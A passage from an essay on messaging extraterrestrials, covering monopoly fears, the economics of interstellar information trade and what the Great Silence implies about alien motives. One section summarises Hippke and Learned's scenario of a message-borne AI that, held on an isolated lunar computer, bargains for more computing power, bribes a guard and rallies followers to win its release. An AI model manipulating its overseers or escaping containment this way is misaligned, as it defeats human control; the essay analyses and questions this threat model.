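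They also doubt that the contents of a message would give one country a decisive advantage. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, because they lacked the physics and the industry. If one country were advanced enough to use an alien discovery quickly, its rivals would probably be close behind. A conversation would also be slow. An answer would take over eight years even from the nearest star, and most stars that SETI searches are at least 200 light years away. Rivals would have plenty of time to build receivers and to steal the rest through spying.

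This is a convincing argument that no country could keep a lasting monopoly on receiving signals. Wisian's figure of a dozen facilities may be more accurate for sending, which needs a powerful transmitter, but a country that controlled what was sent still could not stop others from hearing the replies.

However, both sides agree that even if a monopoly is impossible, a war could start because a government believes it is possible, or thinks a rival does. Wright and colleagues argue that guards and secrecy would encourage this belief, since outsiders would suspect a discovery even if there had been none. They recommend publishing raw data as soon as possible and explaining to officials in advance why a monopoly would fail. They point to ITER, the international fusion project, whose members have agreed to share results even though they include rivals such as the United States and China.

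Openness seems the better policy, and Wisian's proposal for shared facilities is close to it. But openness depends on governments believing scientists at a very tense moment. Wisian and Traphagan expect states to ignore any protocol scientists have written if they think vital interests are at stake. Wright and colleagues reply that states also want prestige, and that announcing the discovery of extraterrestrials would bring them a lot of it. Neither side can say how likely a war would be.

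When astronomers only detect a signal, nobody has yet spoken for Earth. With METI, a group that gets a reply has already chosen what to say and begun the conversation, and Wright and colleagues think governments may be less inclined to cooperate if one party starts with that advantage.

### What a message would add

An altruist that already knows about Earth gains little from a greeting. It can see that the planet has life, and if it has a probe nearby, it probably knows about wars and hospitals too. If it wanted to help and thought help would do good, it could start without an invitation.

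A message would matter if an altruistic civilisation were waiting to be asked. Baum and colleagues suggest that extraterrestrials may have picked up Earth's stray radio signals but will not answer until they receive a deliberate one. Allen Tough ran a small test of a similar idea in 1996, Brin recounts, by setting up a website that invited any probe reading the internet to make itself known. He took precautions against hoaxes and never received a reply he could verify. Any watcher in the solar system that was waiting only for an invitation has therefore had one. A more distant civilisation may not have had time to respond, since even an answer to the 2017 message to Luyten's Star could not arrive before the early 2040s.

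The watchers might have a stricter condition, such as a programme of messages lasting many years. Wright and colleagues suggest that the watchers may be waiting for evidence that humans can overcome their rivalries and work together. If so, a message sent by a small group without consulting anyone would be unlikely to impress them.

A greeting could make the most difference if it reached an altruistic civilisation that had not noticed Earth. Even then, advice from 50 light years away would arrive at least a century after the greeting left Earth. It could help only with dangers that humanity had survived until then or had not yet met.

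## Trade, and why information would be the currency

Extraterrestrials who would not help humanity for nothing might still trade with it if humans could supply something they wanted. Gertz told Nautilus that they might simply want to barter, which he called his "opinion as a businessman". He does not think this possibility makes transmitting safe, because nobody knows what extraterrestrials intend, and if they were hostile, their power to harm Earth could be absolute.

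### Brin's argument

Brin made the best-known case for interstellar trade in 2009, as part of an argument against METI. Because reciprocity is much more common in nature than altruism, he thinks an alien species is more likely to understand a fair deal than a gift. Commerce is the most common peaceful activity among humans, so extraterrestrials who deal peacefully with strangers will probably trade with them. The main and perhaps only merchandise between stars would be information, such as inventions, art and literature. Brin suspects that humanity has only its culture to offer.

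Brin concludes that anyone who broadcasts human culture to the stars is giving away what Earth has to sell. The two Voyager probes carry recordings of music and other samples of life on Earth, and he remarks that nobody involved thought to set a price. In *SETI, METI and the Fermi Paradox* (2020), he makes the same complaint about a proposal to transmit the entire internet. He imagines the recipients replying, "Thanks for the terrific free samples!" and asking what humanity has to trade.

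Animal behaviour is weaker evidence for interstellar trade than Brin suggests. He writes that most animals seem to grasp some degree of trade. Many species do exchange services, as when a bee drinks nectar and carries pollen, but neither the bee nor the flower has to understand the arrangement, and both benefit at once. Biologists know of far fewer animals that do a favour and wait for its return, as traders in different planetary systems would have to. Human commerce is better evidence, because people have often traded with strangers whose language they did not speak. A technological society also has to divide its labour, which probably makes exchange familiar to it, although ants divide their labour without trading and an intelligent species might too.

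Brin is not alone in thinking that information would be the currency. *The Contact Hypothesis* describes a project that combined symposia with simulated meetings between humans and aliens, and reports that the participants never doubted the two sides would trade in ideas, art and knowledge. There are also reasons to expect this that don't depend on valuing art.

### Why goods lose to information

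Delivering one kilogram at a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 9 × 10^14 joules, or about 12 million dollars' worth of electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour. Radio is much cheaper. Suppose two civilisations 50 light years apart each have a dish a kilometre wide and use a wavelength of 3 centimetres. With a good receiver, the theoretical minimum energy needed to send each bit, the smallest unit of information, is about 0.06 joules. Even at one joule per bit, sending a one-megabyte book would take 11 cents' worth of electricity. The energy needed to deliver one kilogram would be enough to send more than a hundred million such books.

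No dish on Earth is that large. Dishes 100 metres wide do exist, but they would need 10,000 times as much energy per bit, so sending a book would take about 1,100 dollars' worth of electricity. This is still trivial compared with shipping a paper copy.

However, radio is not always the most efficient way to send information. A memory card that holds a terabyte weighs about a quarter of a gram, so a kilogram of them holds some 4,000 terabytes. That is about 35 times as much as the kilometre-wide dishes could send with the same energy, if we ignore the mass of the ship and its fuel. *Interstellar Probes* (Freitas, 1980) similarly concludes that advanced societies would need about as much energy to send signals as to send probes. But the ship would take 500 years instead of 50, and its cargo would still be valuable for the information it held.

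Slow delivery also makes goods more expensive because of interest. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, the economist Paul Krugman worked out by how much (Krugman, 2010). He wrote the paper in 1978, partly as a joke, and describes its subject as silly but its analysis as sound. In his example, a merchant on the planet Trantor sends a cargo to Earth, exchanges it for Earth's goods and brings those home to sell. If the voyage takes N years each way, the merchant's money is tied up for 2N years. Invested at home at an annual interest rate r, it would have grown by a factor of (1 + r)^(2N), so the trip is worthwhile only if the goods brought back sell for at least that many times the original outlay.

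If Trantor is 12 light years away and the ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light, the round trip takes 240 years. At 3 per cent interest, the goods must sell for about 1,200 times what the merchant spent. Competition between merchants would not remove this markup. Even if the ship and its fuel were free, a crate of tea that traded for one crate of Trantorian spice on Earth would have to trade for about 1,200 on Trantor.

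Clocks run slower on a faster ship, so interest can be calculated in the ship's time or the planets'. At 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, a round trip to a planet 50 light years away takes just over 100 years on the planets but only 10 on the ship. At 3 per cent annual interest, the merchant's money would grow almost twentyfold in the planets' time, but only by about a third in the ship's. Krugman shows that the planets' time is the right one to use, because the merchant could have bought a bond and left it at home to earn interest for the full hundred years. A ship this fast also needs far more energy, since each kilogram carries about 1,800 times as much as it would at a tenth of the speed of light.

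Interest might matter much less to an old civilisation. A rate of 3 per cent is plausible for a growing economy, but no civilisation can grow that fast for long, because in a thousand years its economy would become seven trillion times larger. If growth has almost stopped and the civilisation's members are patient, the rate might be 0.1 per cent, and the 240-year voyage would then add only 27 per cent to the price. Moving the cargo would still take the same amount of energy.

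Both problems are smaller for someone who sends information. The sender keeps the original, so only the expense of transmission is tied up while the message travels. The sender must still wait at least 24 years for payment if the buyer is 12 light years away.

Payment would probably also have to be information. In Krugman's model, a merchant who moved to Earth could hold a bond on Trantor and sell it to somebody travelling the other way. If nobody travels, a claim on wealth around another star is worthless, because its owner can never spend it there or bring anything back. Barter, as Gertz suggested, would therefore be the natural form of trade between civilisations that exchange only signals.

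Some writers are more hopeful about trade in goods. *Xenology* holds that travel and commerce between stars should be simple for civilisations that command the energy of a star or a galaxy. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe* reports a suggestion that civilisations whose stars had died might wander from system to system, living partly by trade. Earth would have little to sell in either case, for the same reasons that it has little worth plundering. The main exceptions are objects that people value for being the originals. Humans pay millions for an original painting when a copy costs almost nothing, and extraterrestrials might value originals too.

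### What Earth could sell

A civilisation far ahead of humanity probably knows most of what human scientists have discovered, because the laws of physics are presumably the same for everyone and a theorem proved on Earth is true everywhere. Humans may have noticed something it overlooked, but they would not know which of their discoveries were new to it until they had learned what it knew.

Human history is different because nobody could work it out from physics. An alien mathematician might rediscover every theorem in Euclid, but would never arrive at the *Odyssey* or the grammar of Basque. The same is true of much of biology, because evolution on Earth depended on accidents such as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and another planet would not produce the same species. Biological information is also compact. A human genome takes up about 6 billion bits, which the kilometre-wide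 dishes could send using less than $100 of electricity.

But information can be available only from Earth and still be worthless, like a list of all the car number plates in Leeds. Whether another civilisation would trade for human culture or a record of Earth's evolution depends on what it could do with them.

Alien scientists might want Earth as a data point. To find out which features of life or society are universal, they would need examples that arose independently, and each new example helps less than the last. In a simple average, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Adding Earth would reduce the error by about 11 per cent for a civilisation that already knew four inhabited planets, but by only 0.005 per cent for one that knew 10,000. Earth's record would therefore be most valuable to a civilisation that had met few others, and Corbet's bored veterans might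 not trade anything for it.

It is even harder to guess who would want human art for its own sake. Music depends on the range of human hearing and on the listener's memory of other music, and a species that communicated by smell might get nothing from it. Brin assumes that novelty has value in itself. Many humans do value it, and watch films from countries they will never visit, but a taste for novelty is no more certain to be universal than altruism is.

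### A buyer with a reason to wait

A civilisation that wanted Earth's independent knowledge might have good reason to keep quiet. Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, argue that the galaxy is either almost empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised, since ships powered by nuclear fusion could reach a tenth of the speed of light. If the galaxy is colonised, its civilisations could have contacted Earth long ago. Kuiper and Morris suggest that they may be waiting until humanity passes some intellectual threshold, because contact before then would risk "extinguishing the only resource on this planet that could be of any value" to them.

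The resource humans could trade is what they have worked out for themselves. If people could ask a much older civilisation for the answers, they would have little reason to look for their own, and their ideas would soon be copies of what that civilisation already had. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Prime Directive* (2015), Robert Rood made the same point, arguing that new ideas are the only thing humanity could offer and that intervention would stop humanity's development.

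These buyers would leave Earth alone for their own benefit, not for Earth's as in the altruistic version of the zoo hypothesis. A forester interested only in money leaves a tree standing until its value starts to grow more slowly than money in the bank. Similarly, a patient civilisation with an interest rate of 0.1 per cent would wait as long as the value of Earth's knowledge doubled at least every 700 years or so. Human knowledge has recently grown much faster than that, though nobody knows how much of it would be new to the buyer.

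A buyer like this would welcome messages from Earth. Sending them doesn't spoil human thought, so the buyer could listen to all of them and answer none. It would get the free samples that Brin complains about, and the senders would probably conclude that nobody was there.

Contact would not necessarily destroy the value of human information, however. A careful civilisation could ask questions without answering any, or trade knowledge from a field in which it expected to learn nothing from humans. Learning that extraterrestrials exist would not teach anyone how to write a novel, though it would still change human philosophy and religion.

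Competition is a bigger problem for this explanation. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) repeats the usual objection to the zoo hypothesis, that not everybody would obey the rule. Competing buyers would have a reason to break it, because a rival might make contact first and spoil what they were all waiting for. Kuiper and Morris, like Harrison, answered that whoever controls this part of the galaxy could settle the matter. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe* recounts that they also allowed for a simpler possibility, that others may be ignoring Earth rather than avoiding it, because they have no reason to open formal contact.

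### Whether the strong would bother to trade

Only Earth can supply information about its own past, but a much more capable civilisation might be better at making anything that both sides can make, such as new proofs or new poems. In standard economic theory, Earth could still sell products in which it has a comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other things to make it than its partner would. It can have this advantage even if it is worse at making everything. In the invented example below, an older civilisation is a hundred times as productive as Earth at proofs and twenty times as productive at poems.

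| | Proofs in a day | Poems in a day | Proofs given up for each poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Older civilisation | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Suppose they trade one poem for three proofs. Both sides gain, although Earth is worse at both tasks. Earth spends a day on a poem and gets proofs that would have taken it three days to find. The older civilisation gives up three proofs for the poem, instead of the five it could have found in the time it would need to write one.

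The older civilisation's gain is small, though, and becomes negligible as the productivity gap widens. If that civilisation were a million times more productive at both tasks, it would still save two proofs on each poem it bought, but it could find two proofs in less than two thousandths of a second, which might be less time than it would need to consider Earth's offer. The example also leaves out the transmitters, the translation and the decades of waiting, any of which could easily outweigh the gain.

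Comparative advantage also doesn't determine the exchange rate. Both sides gain at any rate between one and five proofs per poem, but at a rate just above one, almost all the gain goes to the older civilisation. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the general point that the theory shows both parties benefit but not how they share the benefits. Earth would have little bargaining power if many other planets also had poems to trade.

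The theory also compares trade only with being left alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that it does not rule out one side gaining more by killing the other and taking its goods. Another commenter there points to the large trade in furs and deerskins between European colonists and Native Americans, whose shell beads, called wampum, were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The post's author replies that the colonists stole far more than they bought. Both could be right, since colonists often traded with peoples whose land they were taking, and being useful suppliers did not save those peoples.

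Conquest is a poor way to get information, however, because an invader could not seize work that humans have yet to produce, and destroying Earth would end the supply. A civilisation that did not want to trade would do better to copy what it wanted. A probe in the solar system might be able to copy books and genomes without anyone noticing. Earth would receive nothing in return but would otherwise be unharmed.

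The other common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023), which is about AI, argues that people draw the wrong lesson from this. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops, and humans could not get most of it by force. Grace estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria in a day for about five dollars' worth of sugar, while a human cleaner charges around 35 dollars an hour. Humans don't hire ants because they cannot explain the job or the pay to them, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise for five minutes. In Grace's account, a weaker side can trade with a stronger one as long as the two can communicate and keep commitments, and the weaker can do something the stronger cannot.

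Humans are better placed to trade than ants, since they can recognise an offer and record what they promised. Some bargains also need very few shared ideas. Grace points out that it would be useful to be able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you". Ordering literature is harder, because the buyer has to explain what it wants. If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right that signals alone cannot carry meaning between civilisations, a buyer could not place such an order, though it might still ask for more of something by sending part of it back.

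A critic of Grace, commenting on *Comparative advantage and AI*, argues that a shared language would not be enough for trade, because an ant sent out to spy could never understand a question about Chinese submarines. Humans might be equally unable to understand what a much older civilisation wanted from them, but they could still supply whatever they produce without being asked. Another commenter compares this with beekeeping. Bees make honey and pollinate plants for their own reasons, and people care about them mainly because they benefit from both. A civilisation that valued human culture might treat Earth similarly. It would have a reason to keep humans alive and productive, but no need to give them anything in return or let them know that it was there.

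## Whether a bargain could be kept, and what to hold back

If Earth were in contact with a civilisation that wanted to trade, and each had information the other wanted, one would have to send first without knowing whether the other would answer. On Earth, a company that pays for a database and never receives it can sue the seller, but no court has power over two planetary systems. A civilisation that took what it wanted and sent nothing back would lose only future trade with the other. The two sides would also have no shared money, and barter works only if each side wants something the other has. With money, Earth could sell poems to one civilisation and use the proceeds to buy proofs from another.

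### Paying for something unseen

Information is harder to sell than most goods because of what the economist Kenneth Arrow called a "fundamental paradox" in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The seller cannot offer a trial, as they could with a horse, because information cannot be taken back once the buyer has it.

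Arrow suggests that buyers may fall back on what similar information has been worth in the past. But if buyers pay an average price, sellers with better information get a poor deal and leave the market, according to *Conditional Recall* (2025). An old civilisation that had heard a hundred dull messages from young planets would offer little for the next one, whatever it contained.

*Conditional Recall* imagines a spy who wants to sell a list of agents' names in Moscow. Its solution combines payment through an intermediary with an imaginary pill that makes people forget. Between stars, there is no intermediary that both sides trust, unless something like Harrison's Galactic Club exists. Forgetting might be easier to arrange, because a buyer could send a program that read Earth's archive, reported whether it was worth having and erased itself. But Earth would have to run a stranger's program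 and trust it not to send the archive home.

A seller can describe some information without giving it away. A mathematician can state a theorem and hold back the proof, so the buyer knows what is on offer and can check the proof when it arrives. Culture is harder to sell this way, because a description of a symphony tells the buyer little about whether they would enjoy it. History is hard to check even after delivery, since nobody 50 light years away could easily tell a true account of the Roman Empire from an invented one.

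The usual answer is to offer a sample. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) model a seller who has to prove her competence to a firm that might not pay once it has the proof. They show when she gains most by giving away part of the information first and selling the rest "in dribs and drabs". Even then, she gets only part of what the information is worth unless a third party joins the deal.

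### How patient the traders must be

Trading in instalments gives the receiver a reason to send something back, because it wants the next instalment. Suppose two civilisations take turns to send. Each instalment is a loss of c to the sender and a gain of b to the receiver, and if either side fails to send, the exchange ends for good. A round is the time a signal takes to go out and an answer to come back. A benefit that arrives one round later is worth a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same benefit now.

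A civilisation whose turn has come can stop, and gain or lose nothing more. If it sends, it loses c now and receives b one round later, which is worth δb today. It then faces the same choice again. Sending every time is therefore worth

(δb − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (δb − c)/(1 − δ)

This is at least as good as stopping only if δb ≥ c, so cooperation lasts only if δ ≥ c/b. The condition is the same if both sides transmit continuously. A cheat then immediately saves the resources used for sending, but keeps receiving for a full round trip, until its silence has reached the other side and the last signals sent before then have arrived.

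With a yearly discount rate r and a distance of d light years, δ = (1 + r)^(−2d). At 10 light years and 1 per cent, δ is about 0.82, so b must be at least about 1.2 times c for each instalment to keep the exchange going. At 50 light years and 3 per cent, δ is about 0.05, and b must be at least about 19 times c. The table gives this minimum ratio of b to c.

| Distance | 0.1 per cent a year | 1 per cent a year | 3 per cent a year |
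|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 50 light years | 1.1 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 200 light years | 1.5 | 54 | 136,000 |

Patience matters more than distance. A civilisation that discounts the future at 0.1 per cent a year could trade across 200 light years on narrower margins than an impatient one would need across 10. Long life also helps, because a trader that may not survive until the answer arrives has to discount it further. If war or collapse has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the exchange, the 19 in the table rises to more than 50.

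Both sides have to meet the condition, so the less patient side sets the limit, and that would probably be Earth. The reply to an instalment sent to a star 50 light years away would take at least 100 years to arrive, so it would benefit the great-grandchildren of the people who paid for the instalment. Governments find it hard to keep a project going for twenty years, and few have kept one going for a hundred.

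Information is cheap to copy, which makes up for much of this. Suppose it takes 1,100 dollars of electricity to send a book 50 light years between 100-metre dishes. Even with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year over the 100-year round trip, sending it makes sense if the reply is worth about 21,000 dollars to people on Earth, and one useful result in medicine would be worth far more. Cheap copying also reduces the temptation to cheat, because a cheat saves only the expense of sending.

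However, c should also include whatever the seller loses by no longer being the only one with the information. Arrow observes that any one buyer can end a seller's monopoly, because information is so easy to copy. The first civilisation to buy human music from Earth, for example, might well go on to supply it to the rest of the galaxy. *Reselling Information* (2020) models a market in which every buyer can copy and resell, and finds that the seller ordinarily earns no more than the information is worth to a single buyer, however many want it. The paper finds one way round this, which is to release nothing until all but one of the buyers have paid, but between stars that could take thousands of years.

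The bargain also fails if both sides know when it will end. Neither side has a reason to send the last instalment, because nothing would follow in return. Neither then has a reason to send the one before it in the hope of receiving the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier instalment. A civilisation that offered only a fixed archive would have this problem. Earth would do better to offer what people continue to produce, because that has no known last instalment.

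The rule that one missed instalment ends the trade is also too strict in practice. A receiver may break down, or a war may interrupt transmission for a decade, and the other side would see only silence. If both sides forgave one missed instalment, the trade would survive such accidents, though a cheat could then take one instalment without sending one in return.

### Who sends first

The derivation assumes that both sides are traders, but the first sender doesn't know this. In the easy case of 10 light years and 1 per cent, with each instalment worth twice its cost, opening with a full instalment makes sense only if there is at least a 22 per cent chance that a trader will hear and answer. If both sides make their first instalment a tenth of the usual size, a chance of about 3 per cent is enough.

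A cheat could reciprocate a small first instalment to get a larger one. *Starting Small and Commitment* examines this problem in partnerships where neither side knows whether the other will betray it. In the best arrangements, the partners generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Two well-meaning partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first. Cheats reveal themselves within a few rounds, but each round would take a century with a civilisation 50 light years away.

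### False, useless and harmful goods

A partner can also cheat by sending rubbish. The receiver could check a proof or test a recipe for an alloy, and stop trading if either failed. A civilisation that sent only history and art would be harder to catch cheating, though a large, consistent body of work is harder to fake than a short one.

Some goods might do damage. Hippke and Learned (2018) point out in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that a hostile civilisation would need fewer resources to destroy humanity with a message than with battleships. A simple image printed on paper could do harm only through its meaning, for example by causing panic with a threat to blow up the Sun. But people would need a computer to read a long technical message, and the computer might run the sender's instructions. If the message were compressed, the method for unpacking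 it would be a program. Even a message written in TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset formulas, could contain a program, because TeX is a complete programming language.

In their main example, the message contains an artificial intelligence that offers to answer questions about a galactic library. Researchers run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10 per cent more computing power. It might also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying, or win followers on Earth who demand its release. Hippke and Learned argue that if it has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape.

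That follows only if the researchers keep it running indefinitely and its yearly chance of escape does not shrink towards zero. With a 1 per cent chance each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century, but only a 1 per cent chance if the researchers destroyed it after a year. Hippke and Learned establish a weaker claim, that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. A reader unwilling to accept any risk would have to destroy the message, which would be possible only if few people had received it. Hippke and Learned themselves think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

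A listener would have the same worry about a message from Earth. Hippke and Learned therefore advise against transmitting any code and recommend a plain-text encyclopedia, images or music in a simple format. This also makes commercial sense, since a cautious customer may refuse to open anything else.

### Sending everything

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, would send far more. In *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?*, he proposes to "feed the Google servers into the transmitter". He accepts that much of the web is repetitive or unsavoury, but thinks the repetition would help a reader decipher it. He believes somebody would eventually have deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs even without the Rosetta Stone, because so many survive.

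The long delay is another reason to send a lot. Shostak told Business Insider that if the listeners are far away, "You might as well just send everything at once". In a New York Times article quoted by BGR, he said that extraterrestrials could then find answers to their questions in the material they already had. Otherwise, a listener 50 light years away who asked Earth what a word meant would wait a century for the answer.

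Shostak estimated that sending the web by microwave at a megabyte a second would take half a year or less. Half a year at that rate carries about 16 terabytes, and the web has since grown far larger. Sending even 16 terabytes over 50 light years with 100-metre dishes would take an 80-gigawatt transmitter and about 17 billion dollars' worth of electricity. Both figures would be lower for a nearer star or a listener with a much bigger dish, but nobody can send the whole web very far with present equipment. The web also contains many programs, some of them malicious, so a listener who followed Hippke and Learned's most cautious advice would destroy the message unread.

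Brin thinks such a broadcast would give away what Earth has to trade, and he calls the people who want to make it "fools" who would "impoverish us". That is too strong, because Earth would keep all its paintings and poems. It would lose only the chance to trade them, and we have not yet found anyone to trade with.

How much that chance is worth depends on what the buyer wants. A scientist studying Earth as one more example of how life evolves might want the genomes and the fossil record only once, and would have no reason to pay for anything after getting a free copy. A buyer who enjoyed novelty would also want next century's novels, and the free archive would encourage that buyer to pay for them.

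### Holding everything back

Brin's advice, if followed strictly, would prevent trade, because Earth cannot trade its culture without telling somebody that it exists. In his dialogue on Centauri Dreams, Cooper applies Brin's point to extraterrestrials and concludes that SETI should stop expecting anyone to broadcast a free *Encyclopedia Galactica*. If each waited for the other to offer something first, two civilisations 10 light years apart could go a million years without trading.

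Brin complains even about the free samples on the Voyager probes, but economic theory offers some support for giving samples away. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, give the example of a manager deciding whether to update a firewall. The right decision is worth 1 to the manager, who is already 90 per cent sure what it is and so would pay at most 0.1 for a conclusive test. The seller thinks either decision is equally likely to be right. She first runs a free partial test, which either proves the manager right or leaves the manager only 50 per cent sure and willing to pay 0.5 for the full test. She puts the probability of the second result at 5/9, so she expects to earn about 0.28, almost three times the 0.1 she could get by selling the full test alone.

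The free test helps her only because she and the manager disagree. When both start with the same beliefs, selling in stages brings in no more than selling everything at once. Earth's position may be closer to hers, since Corbet's bored veterans would expect nothing new from a young planet. A good sample could change their minds, but it could also confirm their opinion.

In *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), the free information that a seller chooses to release never benefits the buyer, so the seller has to release it without the buyer's consent, for instance by making it public. A radio signal can be released this way, because anyone with a suitable receiver can pick it up without agreeing to any terms.

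A very large gift might instead earn goodwill. People often feel obliged to return a favour, and extraterrestrials might too. But in the repeated game, a trader sends something only to get the next instalment, so a gift it has already received gives it no reason to reciprocate. An altruist would help without a gift. A gift could make a difference to a civilisation between the two, with some sense of obligation but not enough kindness to help unprompted.

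### A small signal

Suppose Earth sends a share s of its archive free, and q is the chance that a trader who receives this share will pay for the rest. Earth can then expect to earn q(1 − s) of what the whole archive would fetch. Sending everything would earn nothing, because there would be nothing left to sell. Silence would also earn nothing, because q would be zero, unless a buyer found Earth by some other means. The best choice is therefore somewhere in between.

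The best share of the archive to send as a free sample is small if a little is enough to persuade. Suppose that 1 per cent of the archive would persuade half of all traders, and half the archive would persuade 90 per cent. The small sample leaves 99 per cent to trade, so on average it earns 49.5 per cent of the whole archive's value. The large one leaves only half and earns 45 per cent. The small sample also takes far fewer resources to send. But if it were so hard to understand that it persuaded only one trader in twenty, the large sample would earn about nine times as much.

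The dispute between Brin and Shostak depends partly on how much a stranger needs in order to understand anything. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) reports a small test in which Busch encoded a message of 75 kilobits, about nine kilobytes, and Reddick deciphered it accurately. With 100-metre dishes, a message of that size could be sent 50 light years for about ten dollars' worth of electricity. Both are scientists from the same culture and species, so the test shows that a short message can be readable but is only weak evidence that extraterrestrials could read one.

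*A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Atri, DeMarines and Haqq-Misra, 2011) also favours short messages, in simple physical or mathematical language and with frequent repetition. They reason that a huge archive of pictures would be useless to a species without sight, however good its computers. They would test drafts on people first, for example by having students in China try to read messages composed by students in the United States. The Arecibo message had only 210 bytes, which is probably too little to interest a buyer, but a message could be much longer without including the whole web. Shostak's own example suggests that sending the whole web is unnecessary, since all surviving Egyptian texts would fill a tiny fraction of 16 terabytes.

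The trade model therefore supports sending a modest, plain sample with an indication that more is available in exchange. Earth could decide what to send next after seeing the answer. From 50 light years away, that answer would arrive a century after the sample was sent. Shostak's case for answering questions in advance becomes more persuasive as the distance, and so the wait, grows.

Several things could undermine this conclusion. Sending only a sample works only if nobody sends the rest, and anyone with a large transmitter could do so, just as any one of Arrow's buyers could break a monopoly. If Kuiper and Morris's silent buyers exist, or a probe is already copying what it wants, Earth has nothing left to trade. Holding back is also pointless if no extraterrestrial civilisation values human culture.

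The calculation also covers only listeners who might trade. A predator or a frightened civilisation could locate Earth from a nine-kilobyte message as easily as from a 16-terabyte one, so keeping the message short would not protect Earth from either.

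## What the silence says about each motive

Almost everything so far has rested on assumptions about what extraterrestrials are like. The only observation that can test them is that astronomers have confirmed no extraterrestrial signal and nobody has destroyed Earth. Some motives make this Great Silence more likely than others do, so it is at least some evidence about motives.

An altruist might teach younger civilisations through a beacon, a powerful transmitter built to be noticed. A trader might advertise. A predator or a frightened civilisation would probably hide, but it might also have attacked Earth already. An indifferent civilisation would do nothing about Earth.

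### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update probabilities with new evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability (its prior) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true (its likelihood). Dividing each product by the total gives the new probabilities, or posteriors, which add up to 1.

Suppose exactly one civilisation is within range of Earth and is equally likely to be any of four types. To keep the example short, frightened civilisations count as predators. All the priors and likelihoods are invented.

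| Type | Prior | Likelihood of silence and survival | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Trader | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Indifferent | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The altruist loses the most probability, because an altruist would probably have contacted us. The predator stays at 0.25 because silence is as likely from a predator as it is on average across the four motives.

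The predator's 0.5 is based on the assumption that half of all predators would have attacked by now, which makes Earth's survival evidence against predators. But this evidence is weak because, as *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* points out, nobody would be here to observe it if Earth had not survived. The same problem affects Brin's argument that probes built to destroy all life are very unlikely to exist because Earth's oxygen would have drawn them here long ago.

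### Perhaps nobody is near

The example also assumes that somebody is there. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody is within range, with the other 50 per cent split equally among the four types. An empty neighbourhood would certainly be silent, so its likelihood is 1 and its posterior rises to 0.67. The indifferent civilisation's posterior is now 0.15, the predator's 0.08, the trader's 0.07 and the altruist's 0.03. The four types keep the same proportions to each other, but the most probable explanation of the silence is now that nobody is within range.

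Civilisations could be fairly numerous and still be too far away. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* takes an optimistic case in which one new civilisation arises in the galaxy every year and each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist at any time, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away. In *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020), Cooper says that with 10,000 civilisations, astronomers would have to search 10 to 20 million stars to find one.

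Humanity may even be alone. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that this was never unlikely, given how little scientists know about the origins of life and intelligence. It also objects to explanations in which other civilisations are hiding, because nearly all of them would have to hide. If 99 per cent did, the remaining 1 per cent should still be visible.

That objection is strong if the exceptions would spread across the galaxy or build something enormous, but weaker if they would only send radio signals. If 990 of 1,000 civilisations within range hid, and astronomers had a 1 per cent chance of noticing each of the other ten, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing all ten.

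*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) varies eight assumptions about how civilisations arise, last and spread, and looks for combinations in which contact has at most a 5 per cent chance of having happened. It finds a great many, and they form a continuum instead of a few distinct clusters. The silence therefore does not point to any one explanation.

### How little anyone has searched

A search can miss a signal by looking in the wrong place, at the wrong time or on the wrong frequency. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) combines such possibilities into a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for the transmitter's position, and one each for the signal's strength, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and repetition rate. It estimates that the large radio searches up to then had together covered about 6 × 10^-18 of this haystack. That is roughly the ratio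 of the water in a large hot tub (8,000 litres) to the water in Earth's oceans.

Newer searches add to this slowly. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that will monitor the point in the sky opposite the Sun for about four years. Anyone in that direction would see Earth pass across the Sun's face, and might choose that moment to signal. The full survey should cover between 5.1 × 10^-21 and 3.1 × 10^-20 of the haystack, or 7 to 41 litres of the oceans. That is typical of a large modern search.

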